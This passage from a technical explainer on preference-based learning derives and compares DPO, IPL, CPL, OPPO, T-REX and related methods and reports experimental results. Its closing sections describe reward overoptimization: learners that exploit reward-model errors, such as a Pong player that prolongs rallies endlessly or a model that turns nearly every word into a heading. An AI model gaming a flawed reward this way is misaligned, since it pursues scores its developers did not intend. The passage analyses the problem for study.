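**3. Put this reward into the Bradley–Terry model.** The model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers have the same prompt, so they share the same Z(x), and it cancels:

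P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(β × log(π*(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β × log(π*(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))).

**4. Fit the learner's policy.** Replacing the unknown π* with the learner's policy π and applying the same logistic loss as for a reward model gives

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))]).

Training needs four log-probabilities for each pair, one for each answer under each of the two policies. The learner doesn't have to generate any new answers.

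Suppose β = 0.1 and training has raised the preferred answer's log-probability by 1 nat and lowered the rejected answer's by 1 nat, both relative to the reference. The margin is 0.1 × (1 − (−1)) = 0.2, and the predicted probability that the teacher prefers y_w is σ(0.2), or about 0.55. The loss is 0.598. Before training, when the learner was identical to the reference, the margin was 0, the predicted probability was 0.50 and the loss was 0.693.

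The preferred answer is now 2.72 times as likely as before and the rejected one 2.72 times less likely, yet the predicted preference has risen by only five percentage points. With a small β, the policy has to change a lot to represent a strong preference. If the teacher would choose y_w nine times out of ten, the ratio between the two answers' probabilities has to grow by a factor of 9^(1/β), which is about 3.5 billion for β = 0.1 and 81 for β = 0.5. Even the larger change can be small per token when spread over long answers, at about 0.11 nats per token for two answers of 100 tokens each.

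Training updates the learner most on pairs it gets wrong. The strength of each update is proportional to one minus the probability that the learner assigns to the recorded preference. This factor is 0.45 in the example, 0.1 when the learner gives the recorded preference a 90% probability, and 0.9 when it gives it only 10%. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

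### What the derivation leaves open

Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO can represent any preferences that fit the Bradley–Terry model, provided the reference policy gives every answer some probability. But a finite dataset may not be enough to find the right policy.

The original objective averages the KL penalty over the learner's own answers, whereas DPO's loss uses only recorded ones. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in their survey, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, that DPO therefore enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution, not during training. Two policies that give the same probabilities to all recorded answers have the same DPO loss, even if one has moved much further from the reference on other answers.

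A related problem is that most pairs have only one label. The loss on such a pair keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin minimises it. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), another method in the survey, instead penalises the squared distance from a fixed target margin, so the loss rises if the margin grows past the target.

Ideally, the reference is the data-collecting policy, the model that wrote the recorded answers. Rafailov and colleagues did not have access to that model for a public set of dialogues from Anthropic, so they first trained another model to copy the preferred answers and used it as the reference. This reduced the mismatch with the data-collecting policy.

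In their experiments, DPO did at least as well as the longer method. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for a policy trained with a reward model and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. The largest models had 6 billion parameters. For dialogue, the researchers could not get a publicly available PPO model to outperform Pythia-2.8B, a base model with no preference training. The results show that DPO is a workable substitute at that scale, but they are weaker evidence of how it compares with a well-tuned live method.

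### Tasks with many steps

DPO treats a whole answer as one action, which doesn't work for a robot. Two clips of the Pusher arm usually start in different states, so Z no longer cancels. The clips also depend on the physics of the task, which the policy doesn't control. Three methods from 2023 deal with these problems by removing different parts of the longer procedure.

**Inverse Preference Learning (IPL)** removes the reward model but keeps Q. For a fixed policy, each reward function leads to exactly one Q, and the equation for Q also works in reverse:

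r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × average of V(s′).

If an action has a reward-to-go of 10 and leads to a state worth 9.5, its own reward must be 0.5 when γ = 1. Hejna and Sadigh put these implied rewards into the Bradley–Terry loss and train Q directly on the comparisons. The algorithm alternates between adjusting Q to make the implied rewards fit the teacher's choices and adjusting V to reflect the better recorded actions in each state. A policy then learns from the recorded actions through the weighted cloning described above.

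IPL still needs transitions, because the implied reward depends on the next state. The compared clips can supply them, and further unlabelled recordings help. It also needs a penalty on large implied rewards. Without one, Q could keep growing throughout training, because adding the same constant to every reward raises Q without changing any comparison between clips of equal length. When Hejna and Sadigh removed the penalty, the score on one simulated hopping task fell from 73.6 to 10.4.

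"Inverse Preference Learning: Preference-based RL without a Reward Function" tests IPL on eight simulated control tasks with human preferences. IPL's average score was higher than that of the paper's own well-tuned reward-model baseline on two tasks, within 5% on four and clearly worse on two. Its results also varied less between training runs. The reward model is therefore unnecessary on most of these tasks, but removing it doesn't reliably improve the policy.

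**Contrastive Preference Learning** (CPL; Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) also removes Q and V, by changing the assumption about how teachers judge. Suppose the arm earns a reward only when the cylinder reaches the goal, and the teacher compares two clips in which it never does. The cylinder moves towards the goal in the first clip and away from it in the second. Both clips have a total reward of zero, so the usual model predicts that the teacher is equally likely to choose either, but a person would clearly prefer the first. CPL instead assumes that the teacher compares the sums of the actions' advantages under the optimal policy. Moving away from the goal then counts against a clip, because it wastes steps that the optimal policy would have used.

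This change makes the mathematics simpler. If the learner's objective includes a bonus for keeping its choices varied, with weight α, then the optimal policy π* satisfies

A(s, a) = α × log π*(a | s).

An action's advantage is thus just its log-probability multiplied by a constant, and the policy can replace the advantage in the preference model. The loss for one pair of clips becomes

loss = −log σ(α × [sum of log π(a | s) over the preferred clip − sum of log π(a | s) over the rejected clip]).

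The full version also discounts later steps by γ. If each clip has 20 steps, α = 0.1 and the log-probability of the actions averages 0.1 nats higher in the preferred clip, the margin is 0.1 × 20 × 0.1 = 0.2, and the predicted preference is again 0.55. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is a special case of their approach in which the clips have a single step and start in the same state.

Like DPO, CPL constrains only the differences between recorded clips, so a policy can fit the data perfectly and still give high probability to unrecorded actions. CPL counters this by multiplying the rejected clip's sum by a number λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, raising the log-probability of both clips by 2 nats increases the margin by 0.1 × (2 − 1) = 0.1, whereas the original loss would not change. Keeping probability on recorded actions therefore lowers the new loss.

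Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six simulated robot-arm tasks, using recordings from policies that succeeded about half the time. When the learner observed positions directly and each clip appeared in only one comparison, CPL beat offline reinforcement learning with a learned reward model on five of the six tasks. When the learner observed images instead, with each clip still in only one comparison, the two methods performed similarly on most tasks, but CPL trained in 10.2 hours rather than 16.5 and used 2.1 million parameters rather than 9.6 million. PPO took 3.84 million extra steps in the live environment and still did not consistently beat CPL, but the researchers found PPO hard to tune.

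A program generated these preferences according to CPL's own assumption about teachers, which probably favours the method. Results with real human labels were mixed. CPL scored 109.1 against 88.6 for the reward-model method on one hopping dataset, but 48.3 against 71.6 on one walking dataset. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the walking labels didn't fit CPL's assumption because a single person had produced them by following rules fixed in advance.

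**Offline Preference-guided Policy Optimization (OPPO)** doesn't express preferences as rewards or advantages. Kang and colleagues argue that a single number per step can lose information. For example, a teacher may want the arm to touch the cylinder only once. Whether a touch is good then depends on whether the arm has already touched the cylinder, so no reward based only on the current state and action can express the rule.

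OPPO trains a network to compress each recorded trajectory into a list of numbers, z, that describes its behaviour. A policy π(a | s, z) learns to reproduce a trajectory when it receives the matching z. At the same time, the algorithm searches for an ideal description, z*, close to those of preferred trajectories and far from those of rejected ones. After training, the learner acts according to π(a | s, z*).

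The comparisons therefore determine which behaviour to request, while the policy learns how to perform it from all the recorded trajectories, including unlabelled ones. Kang and colleagues report that OPPO outperformed earlier methods, even offline reinforcement learning with the true reward. But z* is found by search and may not match any recorded trajectory, in which case the policy has to extrapolate.

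### Does the learner imitate the preferred answers?

These methods look quite different from behaviour cloning, but Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, argue that they are a form of it. On this reading, the learner imitates the distribution of preferred answers in the dataset. The argument begins with a policy built from a reward model:

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)) / Z(x).

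Cloning the preferred answers with this policy means choosing r to make them as probable as possible. For each pair, this amounts to minimising

−r(x, y_w) + log(sum of π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)) over all answers).

The sum is again too large to compute, so Xiao and colleagues approximate it by treating the reference as if it gave a probability of one half to each of the two recorded answers and zero to all others. Up to a constant, the expression then becomes −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), which is the loss for fitting a reward model. The later reinforcement learning step transfers π_r into a policy that can write answers directly. Xiao and colleagues also derive DPO's loss from an imitation objective with a related argument.

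The approximation matters a great deal. Suppose, for example, that a model gives a good answer to a prompt 10% of the time and a bad one otherwise. A teacher compares pairs of its answers and, in pairs with one good and one bad answer, prefers the good one 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1. Most pairs contain two bad answers, so only about 14% of the preferred answers are good, and a learner that copied them exactly would also be right about 14% of the time. With the same model as the reference, the best policy for the KL-regularised objective gives the good answer 23% of the time when β = 1 and over 99.9% of the time when β = 0.1.

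"Imitating the preferred answers" accurately describes where the training signal comes from, but it understates how well the policy can do. Even a teacher who never made a mistake would raise the share of good answers among the preferred ones to only 19%. A policy that learns why some answers are preferred can give such answers far more often than they appear in the data.

Experiments support this. Rafailov and colleagues found that training only on the preferred summaries did not significantly improve the starting model. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, GPT-4 favoured DPO's output over the dataset's preferred answers 57.6% of the time for summaries and 59.4% for dialogues, whereas exact copies of those answers would win about half the time. These margins depend on the judge, and Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4 could favour longer, more repetitive summaries than people do.

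The learner learns the teacher's preferences among the kinds of answers the data-collecting policy produces, which is different from learning to copy the teacher. In most preference datasets for language models, another model wrote both answers and the teacher only chose between them. If neither answer resembles what the teacher would have written, the comparison shows which one the teacher dislikes less, but not what the teacher would have done. Even if the teacher had written both, the preferred answers would be a selection of the teacher's better attempts, not a representative sample of how the teacher acts.

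### What each method needs

The table lists what each method needs besides the comparisons, which include the compared answers or clips. All of these learners can encounter unfamiliar situations in use, so the last column covers only problems that arise during training or from its result.

| Method | Live environment | Recorded transitions | Reference policy | Where behaviour absent from the data comes in |
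|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, then live reinforcement learning | yes | no | usually, for language models | The reward model has to score the learner's new behaviour throughout training. |
| Reward model, then offline reinforcement learning | no | yes | no | Some algorithms estimate Q for actions that nobody recorded. |
| DPO | no | no | yes | The probabilities of unrecorded answers can change without any check. |
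| IPL | no | yes, which the compared clips can supply | no | The policy and Q have to extrapolate to unrecorded states and actions. |
| CPL | no | no | no | Without the λ adjustment, a policy can fit the data perfectly and still favour unrecorded actions. |
| OPPO | no | yes, as whole trajectories | no | The ideal description z* may match no recorded trajectory. |

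## Can recorded preferences make the learner better than its teacher?

People often know which of two actions is better and still take the worse one. A learner that copies their actions copies these lapses. If it trains on their comparisons instead, it can in principle take the better action every time.

### Two actions

Suppose the Pusher arm can start an episode by pushing left or right. The teacher's reward-to-go is 0.8 for left and 0.6 for right. The teacher chooses each half the time, so it earns 0.7 on average. Behaviour cloning reproduces the even split, so a cloned learner also earns about 0.7, no matter how many demonstrations it has.

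If the teacher compares the two actions and the answers follow the logistic model, each label favours left with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.2)), or about 55%. A learner that follows a single label earns 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.71 on average, slightly more than the teacher. With n labels, the share that favours left averages 0.55 and has a standard deviation of about 0.5/√n. For the majority to favour left with 95% probability, the 0.05 margin above one half must equal 1.645 standard deviations, which takes about 270 comparisons. The learner then earns 0.79 on average. It couldn't learn which action is better from the teacher's own choices, because the teacher chooses each action equally often whichever is better.

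Smaller differences take more comparisons to detect. If left were worth only 0.1 more than right, the learner would need about 1,080 comparisons to reach the same confidence. A task with 100 separate decisions like the original one would take 27,000 comparisons if nothing learned in one state applied to another, so in practice the learner needs a model that generalises between states.

### Who finishes the episode?

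The figure of 0.8 assumes that the teacher acts for the rest of the episode after the push to the left, but in use the learner has to do that itself. Suppose the push leads to a state for which nobody recorded any comparisons, perhaps because the developer collected them only for the opening move. If the learner earns 0.3 from there, it ends up 0.4 below the teacher, even though it learned the teacher's preference correctly.

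Learning the preference even makes the learner worse in this case. A learner that chose its opening move at random, and matched the teacher after going right, would earn (0.3 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.45. More comparisons of the opening moves can't help, because they make the learner more likely to go left. AURORAE, the live method by Sekhari and colleagues, avoids the problem by asking the teacher about the state the learner has just reached.

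The performance difference lemma makes the condition precise. Let g(s) be the average advantage of the learner's actions in state s, measured under the teacher's policy. At each step, the lemma averages g(s) over the learner's states. Adding and subtracting the average in the recorded states gives

learner's reward − teacher's reward = R + D,

where

- R is the sum over steps of the average of g(s) in the *recorded* states;
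- D is the sum over steps of the average of g(s) in the *learner's* states minus the average in the recorded ones.

This split is an inference from the lemma, not a theorem that Sekhari and colleagues prove. Recorded comparisons of reward-to-go can make R positive, because the best action in every recorded state has an advantage of at least zero, but these comparisons don't limit D.

In the example, left has an advantage of 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 in the opening state. If the only later states on record follow a push to the right, where the learner matches the teacher, then R = 0.1. But the learner always goes left and then earns 0.5 less than the teacher would have, so D = −0.5. The total is −0.4, as before.

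A small shift in the state distribution can cancel a substantial gain. Suppose g(s) always lies between −M and M, and δ is the share of visits that would have to move to other states for the recorded distribution to match the learner's. Then D can be as low as −2 × M × δ × H. A learner that gains 0.05 per step in the recorded states over 100 steps has R = 5. If M = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, D can be as low as −5, which would cancel the learner's entire advantage over the teacher.

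### What does a comparison express?

The calculation above treats each label as a judgement about the teacher's reward-to-go, as AURORAE does. Other methods assume the label reflects the return, the total reward collected in each clip. Contrastive Preference Learning (Hejna et al.) assumes it reflects regret, or how much reward the actions lose compared with optimal behaviour.

These quantities can rank the same two actions differently. Suppose the teacher would earn 0.8 after going left and 0.6 after going right, while an ideal player would earn 0.8 after left and 1.0 after right. The recorded clips come from a clumsy policy that earned 0.3 after left and 0.6 after right.

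| What the label expresses | Left | Right | More likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's reward-to-go | 0.8 | 0.6 | left, 55% |
| Total return of the clip | 0.3 | 0.6 | right, 57% |
| Regret of the opening action | 0.2 | 0 | right, 55% |

A person who clicks on a clip doesn't indicate which quantity they had in mind. A developer may therefore misread the labels, which can lead them to train the learner to prefer the wrong action.

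The choice of label also affects how the learner could surpass its teacher. Reward-to-go labels identify one-step improvements on the teacher's policy, but each improvement depends on the learner then continuing at least nearly as well as the teacher would. Total-return labels, which don't depend on how the teacher would continue, show what the teacher values. The learner must then work out how to get more of it, either in a live environment or from recorded transitions. Regret labels point directly to the ideal policy, but only if the teacher can recognise ideal play.

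### Learning from ranked attempts

The best-known evidence that a learner can outperform its recordings comes from T-REX, which Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. T-REX starts with a few poor attempts at a task, ranked from worst to best by total return. It fits a reward model to the ranking, then trains a policy on that reward in a live environment, with no further labels.

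Earlier methods inferred a reward from demonstrations by looking for one that made the demonstrator appear nearly optimal, so if the demonstrator was bad at the task, the learner was too. These methods can't rule out a reward of zero everywhere, because all behaviour is optimal under it. Ranking the attempts solves this problem, since the better attempt must receive a higher total reward. If attempts that get further in a game rank higher, a reward model may also give high scores to progress that no attempt achieved.

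Brown and colleagues recorded 12 episodes of each of eight Atari games, played by a program at different stages of its training, and ranked them by their true scores. To get enough training examples, they cut most of the episodes into short clips and compared the clips, assuming that one from a higher-ranked episode was better. They found it best to start the clip from the better episode no earlier than the other clip, so that they never compared an early part of a good game with a late part of a bad one. The reward model's input was the screen with the score hidden. They then ran a reinforcement learning algorithm for 50 million frames.

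| Game | Best recorded episode | T-REX | Cloning from observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | 568 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | 13 |
| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 | 8 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 | 150 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 | 88 |

T-REX beat the best recorded episode in seven of the eight games and more than doubled that episode's score in four. These figures are the best averages from three training runs, so a typical run may do worse. The "teacher" was also a half-trained player paired with a flawless judge, and T-REX outperformed only the player.

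The reward model extrapolated unevenly across games. On five of them, it correctly predicted the scores of playthroughs that were much better than any it had trained on. On Q*bert it predicted poorly, but the learner still earned many points by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that appears in none of the recordings. On Pong, the reward model came to give high rewards to long playthroughs without a clear result. On Hero, the learner scored nothing, which Brown and colleagues attribute to poor extrapolation and the game's complexity.

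Rankings from real people were much less accurate, agreeing with the true scores in 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. Brown and colleagues collected these rankings by showing pairs of recordings to online workers, gathering six labels per pair and keeping the most common answer. T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. In a simulated hopping task, it tolerated artificial errors in up to about 15% of pairs.

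T-REX learned its reward entirely from recorded rankings but trained in a live environment, where it could observe the results of its own actions. *TROFI* (2025) fits the same kind of reward to a ranked subset of a fixed dataset, and its learner must also infer the results of its actions from recorded transitions.

### Behaviour that nobody demonstrated

Shin and colleagues used their method, OPAL, to test whether a learner can learn without the live environment. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023), a longer version of this work, renames the method OPRL and measures how often the learner performs behaviour that was rare in its data.

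In one task, a cart moves along a track with a pole hinged to it. The dataset contained 1,000 episodes of 200 steps each, all from a random controller. Separate learners trained on comparisons that favoured either balancing the pole upright or swinging it round like a windmill, always while keeping the cart in view. The table gives the average number of steps per episode on which each behaviour occurred.

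| Behaviour | Random recordings | Trained learner |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing | 23.1 | 111.4 |
| Windmill, clockwise | 71.4 | 128.2 |
| Windmill, counter-clockwise | 72.1 | 190.4 |

The same recordings worked for all three behaviours because the labels only had to pick out different parts of them. In a maze task, 25 comparisons were enough to teach a learner to reach its goal by a longer route that avoided a forbidden area. In a user study, all six volunteers taught the simulated robot to circle counter-clockwise, as in the earlier example.

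These learners far outperformed the policies that produced their data, but those policies were random controllers, which are easy to beat. Random controllers also visit many different states, including ones a competent player would avoid, so the learners could combine parts of recorded episodes into a new sequence without relying much on states missing from the data. A dataset of skilled but similar episodes would give them fewer parts to combine.

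OPRL's success also depended on which recordings the teacher judged. The method trains several reward models and has the teacher judge the pair of recordings on which they disagree most. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and offline training with the true reward scores 100, choosing pairs this way scored 93.5 in a small maze, compared with 78.2 for random pairs. But in a traffic task, random pairs scored higher, 110.1 against 89.0. A program generated the labels in these tests from the true reward.

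### When the reward hardly matters

A high score on an offline benchmark doesn't prove that a policy learned the preferences. To check this, Shin and colleagues replaced every reward in 17 standard datasets with zero or with the dataset's average reward, then trained policies with weighted behaviour cloning.

| Dataset | True reward | Average reward everywhere | Zero everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
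| Running, medium-quality recordings | 4,096.0 | 3,984.4 | 3,898.3 |
| Hopping, medium-quality recordings | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 963.6 |
| Hopping, expert recordings | 571.7 | 617.2 | 427.6 |
| Small maze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 |
| Medium maze | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 |

On the two hopping datasets, a constant reward performed slightly better than the true one. Shin and colleagues kept only five of the 17 datasets for their main tests because an uninformative baseline performed too close to the true reward on the other twelve. The reward mattered most when the recordings were random or came from many different tasks, as in the mazes.

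This is partly due to the algorithm. If every reward is zero, every advantage is zero too, so weighted cloning gives all recorded actions the same weight and becomes ordinary behaviour cloning, which already produces a good policy when the recordings come from an expert.

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2023) reports that, on many benchmark datasets, offline learners produced good and safe policies even when the rewards were the negatives of the true ones. Li attributes this to pessimism, which means scoring a behaviour by the lowest value consistent with the data. A pessimistic learner has a reason to stay in familiar states whatever the reward is. If a walking robot never falls in the recordings, falling is unfamiliar, so the learner keeps walking.

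This instinct makes a policy more robust to mistaken preferences, but it also makes the effect of the preferences hard to test. A method that scores well on the hopping recordings may have learned nothing from its comparisons. One safeguard is to repeat the experiment with constant rewards or shuffled labels and report only the improvement over that control. The maze and cart results are more convincing because the requested behaviour is too rare in the recordings to be learned from them alone. In the T-REX robot tasks, Brown and colleagues added a standard penalty for large torques to the learned reward. As a related check, they tested the penalty alone and found that it did not make the robots move forward.

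### Choosing the best recordings

A developer can also use preferences to decide how much to imitate each demonstration. *Limited Preference Aided Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations* (Cao, Luo and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called PAIL, which fits a reward model to comparisons and weights each recorded trajectory in proportion to exp(predicted return / β). With β = 10, a trajectory whose predicted return is 20 higher gets about 7.4 times the weight.

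With weighting alone, a learner that matches the weighted data exactly can't have a higher expected return than the best recorded trajectory, because its expected return is a weighted average of the recorded returns. PAIL gets past this limit by letting the learner act in a live environment and periodically adding its most promising new trajectories to the demonstrations. The teacher also provides further comparisons from the enlarged collection.

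With ten imperfect initial trajectories and 60 comparisons, PAIL outperformed the best initial trajectory in 16 of 18 combinations of task and dataset. Cao and colleagues then removed parts of the method on one walking task. With weighting alone, the learner improved towards the level of the best recorded trajectory. It clearly passed that level only when they added the new trajectories. These results are good evidence for combining preferences with practice, but they do little to show that a fixed recording is enough.

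The reward model was less reliable on behaviour outside the demonstrations. On the walking task, its scores correlated at 0.91 with the true rewards on the demonstrations, including those PAIL had added. On behaviour collected by two other learning algorithms, the correlation fell to 0.65 and 0.70. On a running task, it fell from 0.86 to 0.12 and 0.60. A learner that searched freely for high scores could easily have reached behaviour where the scores matched the true rewards poorly.

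In *Feedback Manipulation Regularization*, Poole and Lee (2026) stay fully offline but replace comparisons with labels marking recorded actions as good or bad. They argue that comparisons are too ambiguous for precise control. If both clips in a pair show a robot crossing a forbidden area, the teacher can prefer the one that crosses it faster, and the learner may take this as approval of crossing the area.

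The FMR method adds a penalty to an ordinary imitation loss. With the standard settings, the penalty for an action that the teacher called bad is the probability the learner gives that action multiplied by log 10, or about 2.3. The penalty is 1.15 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.23 at 0.1, so training moves probability towards other actions. When the teacher called an action good, FMR instead penalises all the alternatives.

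Poole and Lee mixed 50 imperfect demonstrations with 10 to 50 that followed the desired behaviour. They measured misalignment as the share of steps on which the learner broke a rule, such as entering a hazard. In a navigation task with labels from a real person, FMR reduced misalignment by up to 92%. The largest reduction, 98%, was for a simulated swimmer with a speed limit. However, a program generated the swimmer's labels from the same rule violations that Poole and Lee used to measure misalignment, so the 98% reflects near-perfect feedback.

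The results depended on how much the imperfect demonstrations overlapped with the desired behaviour. The 92% reduction was for a route through the centre of the map, which many imperfect demonstrations also crossed. For a route along the edge, which they rarely followed, the best reduction was 67%. On that route, the learner could use the labels to avoid bad actions, but not to learn good actions that were missing from the demonstrations.

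FMR also outperformed Contrastive Preference Learning on the navigation tasks when both used the same feedback, which Poole and Lee converted into comparisons for Contrastive Preference Learning. The two methods performed similarly on the swimming and hopping tasks. These results show that a learner can do better than the mixture of demonstrations it trained on if someone has marked the bad parts. They don't show that FMR can surpass a good teacher, because it was trained to reproduce the behaviour in the desired demonstrations.

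### Weak answers and a stronger model

Evidence from language models is different because the learner starts out about as good as the models that wrote its data, or better. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) started with an 8-billion-parameter model that had instruction training but no preference training. They generated pairs of answers with two smaller models, then used DPO to train the 8-billion-parameter model to prefer the answer from the larger of the two smaller models. No person or strong model judged the answers.

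The learner began with an average score of 57.2 on 11 benchmarks.

| Preferred answers from | Score of that model | Rejected answers from | Learner's score after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion parameters | 57.5 | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 63.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 55.5 | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 45.8 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 59.3 |

The best result was slightly higher than the 63.0 obtained with a public preference dataset that used answers from much stronger models and labels from GPT-4o. For that best result, however, the small model was already level with the learner. The third row is the clearer test because the preferred answers came from a model 11.4 points weaker than the learner, and the gain was only 2.1 points.

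Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs of answers from weaker, older models. Copying the preferred answers lowered its average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

Geng and colleagues explain this with a theorem about a simple classifier. Let α be the alignment between a model and the correct answer, where 1 means perfect and 0 means no better than chance. Two teachers with alignments α_c and α_r provide the preferred and rejected labels, and the student starts at α_0. Training can improve the student if

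(α_c − α_r) × (1 − α_0²) − α_0 × o > 0,

where o measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors points in the same direction as the student's own error. Subtracting the weaker teacher from the stronger one leaves a direction that leads towards the correct answer, even if both teachers are poor. Suppose α_c = 0.5, α_r = 0.3 and α_0 = 0.8, which correspond to accuracies of about 67%, 60% and 80%. The first term is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072, so the student can improve as long as o is below 0.09.

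In a problem with many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost perpendicular and o is close to zero. But language models trained on similar text may well share errors, and the theorem does not determine how large o is for them. The theorem also holds only if training stops in time, because a student trained for too long begins to learn the teachers' mistakes.

A quality difference is not always enough in practice either. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. The learner's gains grew with the difference in quality until that difference reached about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. When the preferred answers came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model, the learner got worse. Its probability of writing either answer fell during training, and Geng and colleagues suspect this did harm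 because even the rejected answers were better than its own.

The source of the answers may matter too. In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) had models write 64 answers to each prompt, scored the answers with a reward model and trained the models on pairs chosen from them. A 9-billion-parameter model improved in 10 of 14 combinations of language and training method, mostly by around a point or less. Training on answers from other models reduced the benefit, although Geng and colleagues obtained large gains from such answers with different models and benchmarks.

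A smaller experiment by Geng and colleagues shows how far this extrapolation can go. They started with a 3-billion-parameter model that wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer, and trained it on pairs in which the preferred answer had three headings and the rejected one had two. Training the model to copy the three-heading answers reduced the average to 4.4, but DPO raised it to 81.1. Reversing the preferences reduced it to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged at 6.1. With DPO on the original pairs, the model had learned that more headings were better and made nearly every word a heading. None of the recorded answers in those pairs had more than three headings, so the data included no examples of an answer being rejected for having too many.

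## What goes wrong when the learner leaves the recorded states?

The model that turned nearly every word into a heading was consistent with all its recorded comparisons. When a learner reaches states outside the recorded data, its behaviour depends on how training generalises those judgements to new states.

If the developer uses a reward model, the learner is trained to get high scores and may get them where the scores are wrong. DPO has no separate reward model, but its loss only compares recorded answers with each other, so training can still shift probability towards answers that nobody has judged.

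### How a search finds the mistakes

With a reward model, the failure develops as follows:

1. The reward model learns from the recorded comparisons. Its scores are roughly right for behaviour like that in the recording.
2. For other behaviour, the scores are extrapolations. Some are too low and others too high.
3. The learner tries many behaviours and repeats those that score well. It therefore drops the underrated ones and keeps the overrated ones.
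4. The learner now spends most of its time where the reward model had no data. No new labels arrive to correct the scores, so training reinforces the mistake.

Suppose the best recorded behaviour has a true reward of 1 and the reward model scores it correctly. The learner can also reach 1,000 unrecorded behaviours that are all worth 0. The model's errors on these are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The largest of 1,000 such errors is about 3.2 on average, so the learner will usually choose a worthless behaviour over the good one. With only ten unrecorded behaviours, the largest error would average about 1.5, so a more thorough search makes a worthless choice more likely.

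The KL penalty limits this effect but can't rule it out. As the derivation of DPO showed, the best policy weights an answer's reference probability by exp(r / β). Suppose the reference model gives a bad answer once in 100,000 attempts, and the reward model overrates that answer by 0.5 while giving all other answers the same score. With β = 0.1, the best policy gives the bad answer 0.15% of the time. If the error is 1 instead, the share rises to 18%.

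*Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the same mechanism in language models, where the problem often comes from overestimated rewards for poor answers outside the data. According to Raheja and Pochhi's survey, the reward model's score typically keeps rising as the policy moves away from the reference, while the true reward rises at first, peaks and then falls. Stopping at the peak would avoid the decline, but the recorded comparisons don't show where the peak is.

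### Collecting every label at the start

An early experiment tested what happens when a learner keeps training after the labels stop. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a reward model and a policy at the same time, while a person kept comparing one- to two-second clips of the policy's recent behaviour. To measure how much these new comparisons mattered, they also ran a version that gathered all its comparisons at the beginning of training.

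In this test, a program labelled the clips according to the true reward. It supplied 700 labels for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game, although an appendix gives 5,000 for what appears to be the version with early labels only. The learner could still practise in the live environment.

The version with early labels performed poorly. In Pong, a game in which two players hit a ball back and forth, it sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but didn't score any. The rallies became extremely long and repeated the same sequence of events.

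Christiano and colleagues attribute this failure to the changing state distribution. A policy visits different states as it learns, so a reward model trained on early behaviour captures only part of the true reward, and maximising that part can lead to bizarre behaviour. Pong is probably a good example. A beginner misses most balls, so early clips would contain many lost points and very few scored ones. From such clips, a reward model could learn that losing a point is bad without learning that scoring one is good, and it would then give an endless rally a high reward.

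The timing of the labels explains the difference, since the program's labels contained no mistakes and the version with fresh questions used about as many labels. Christiano and colleagues also conclude that human feedback in general has to be interleaved with learning. Their experiment is weaker evidence for that, because clips from the start of training cover an especially narrow range of states. T-REX, which learned from recordings of several stages of a player's training, did well on most Atari games without any fresh labels.

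### Accurate on comparisons, wrong when optimised

A reward model can have a low error on comparisons held back from training and still lead to high *regret*, which here means the reward the learner loses relative to the best policy. Testing on those comparisons therefore doesn't reliably prevent these failures.

Suppose a useless trick appears in one recorded clip out of 1,000. The reward model scores everything else correctly, on a scale from 0 to 1, but gives the trick a score of 2 when it is worth 0. Only about 0.2% of randomly chosen pairs include the trick, so the model is at least 99.8% accurate. A learner that maximises the score will use the trick in every episode and earn 0 instead of 1, the largest possible loss. The model's accuracy is high because the trick is rare in the recording, but the learner performs it 1,000 times as often. If the trick never appears in the recording,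 the model can be 100% accurate and the loss is just as large.

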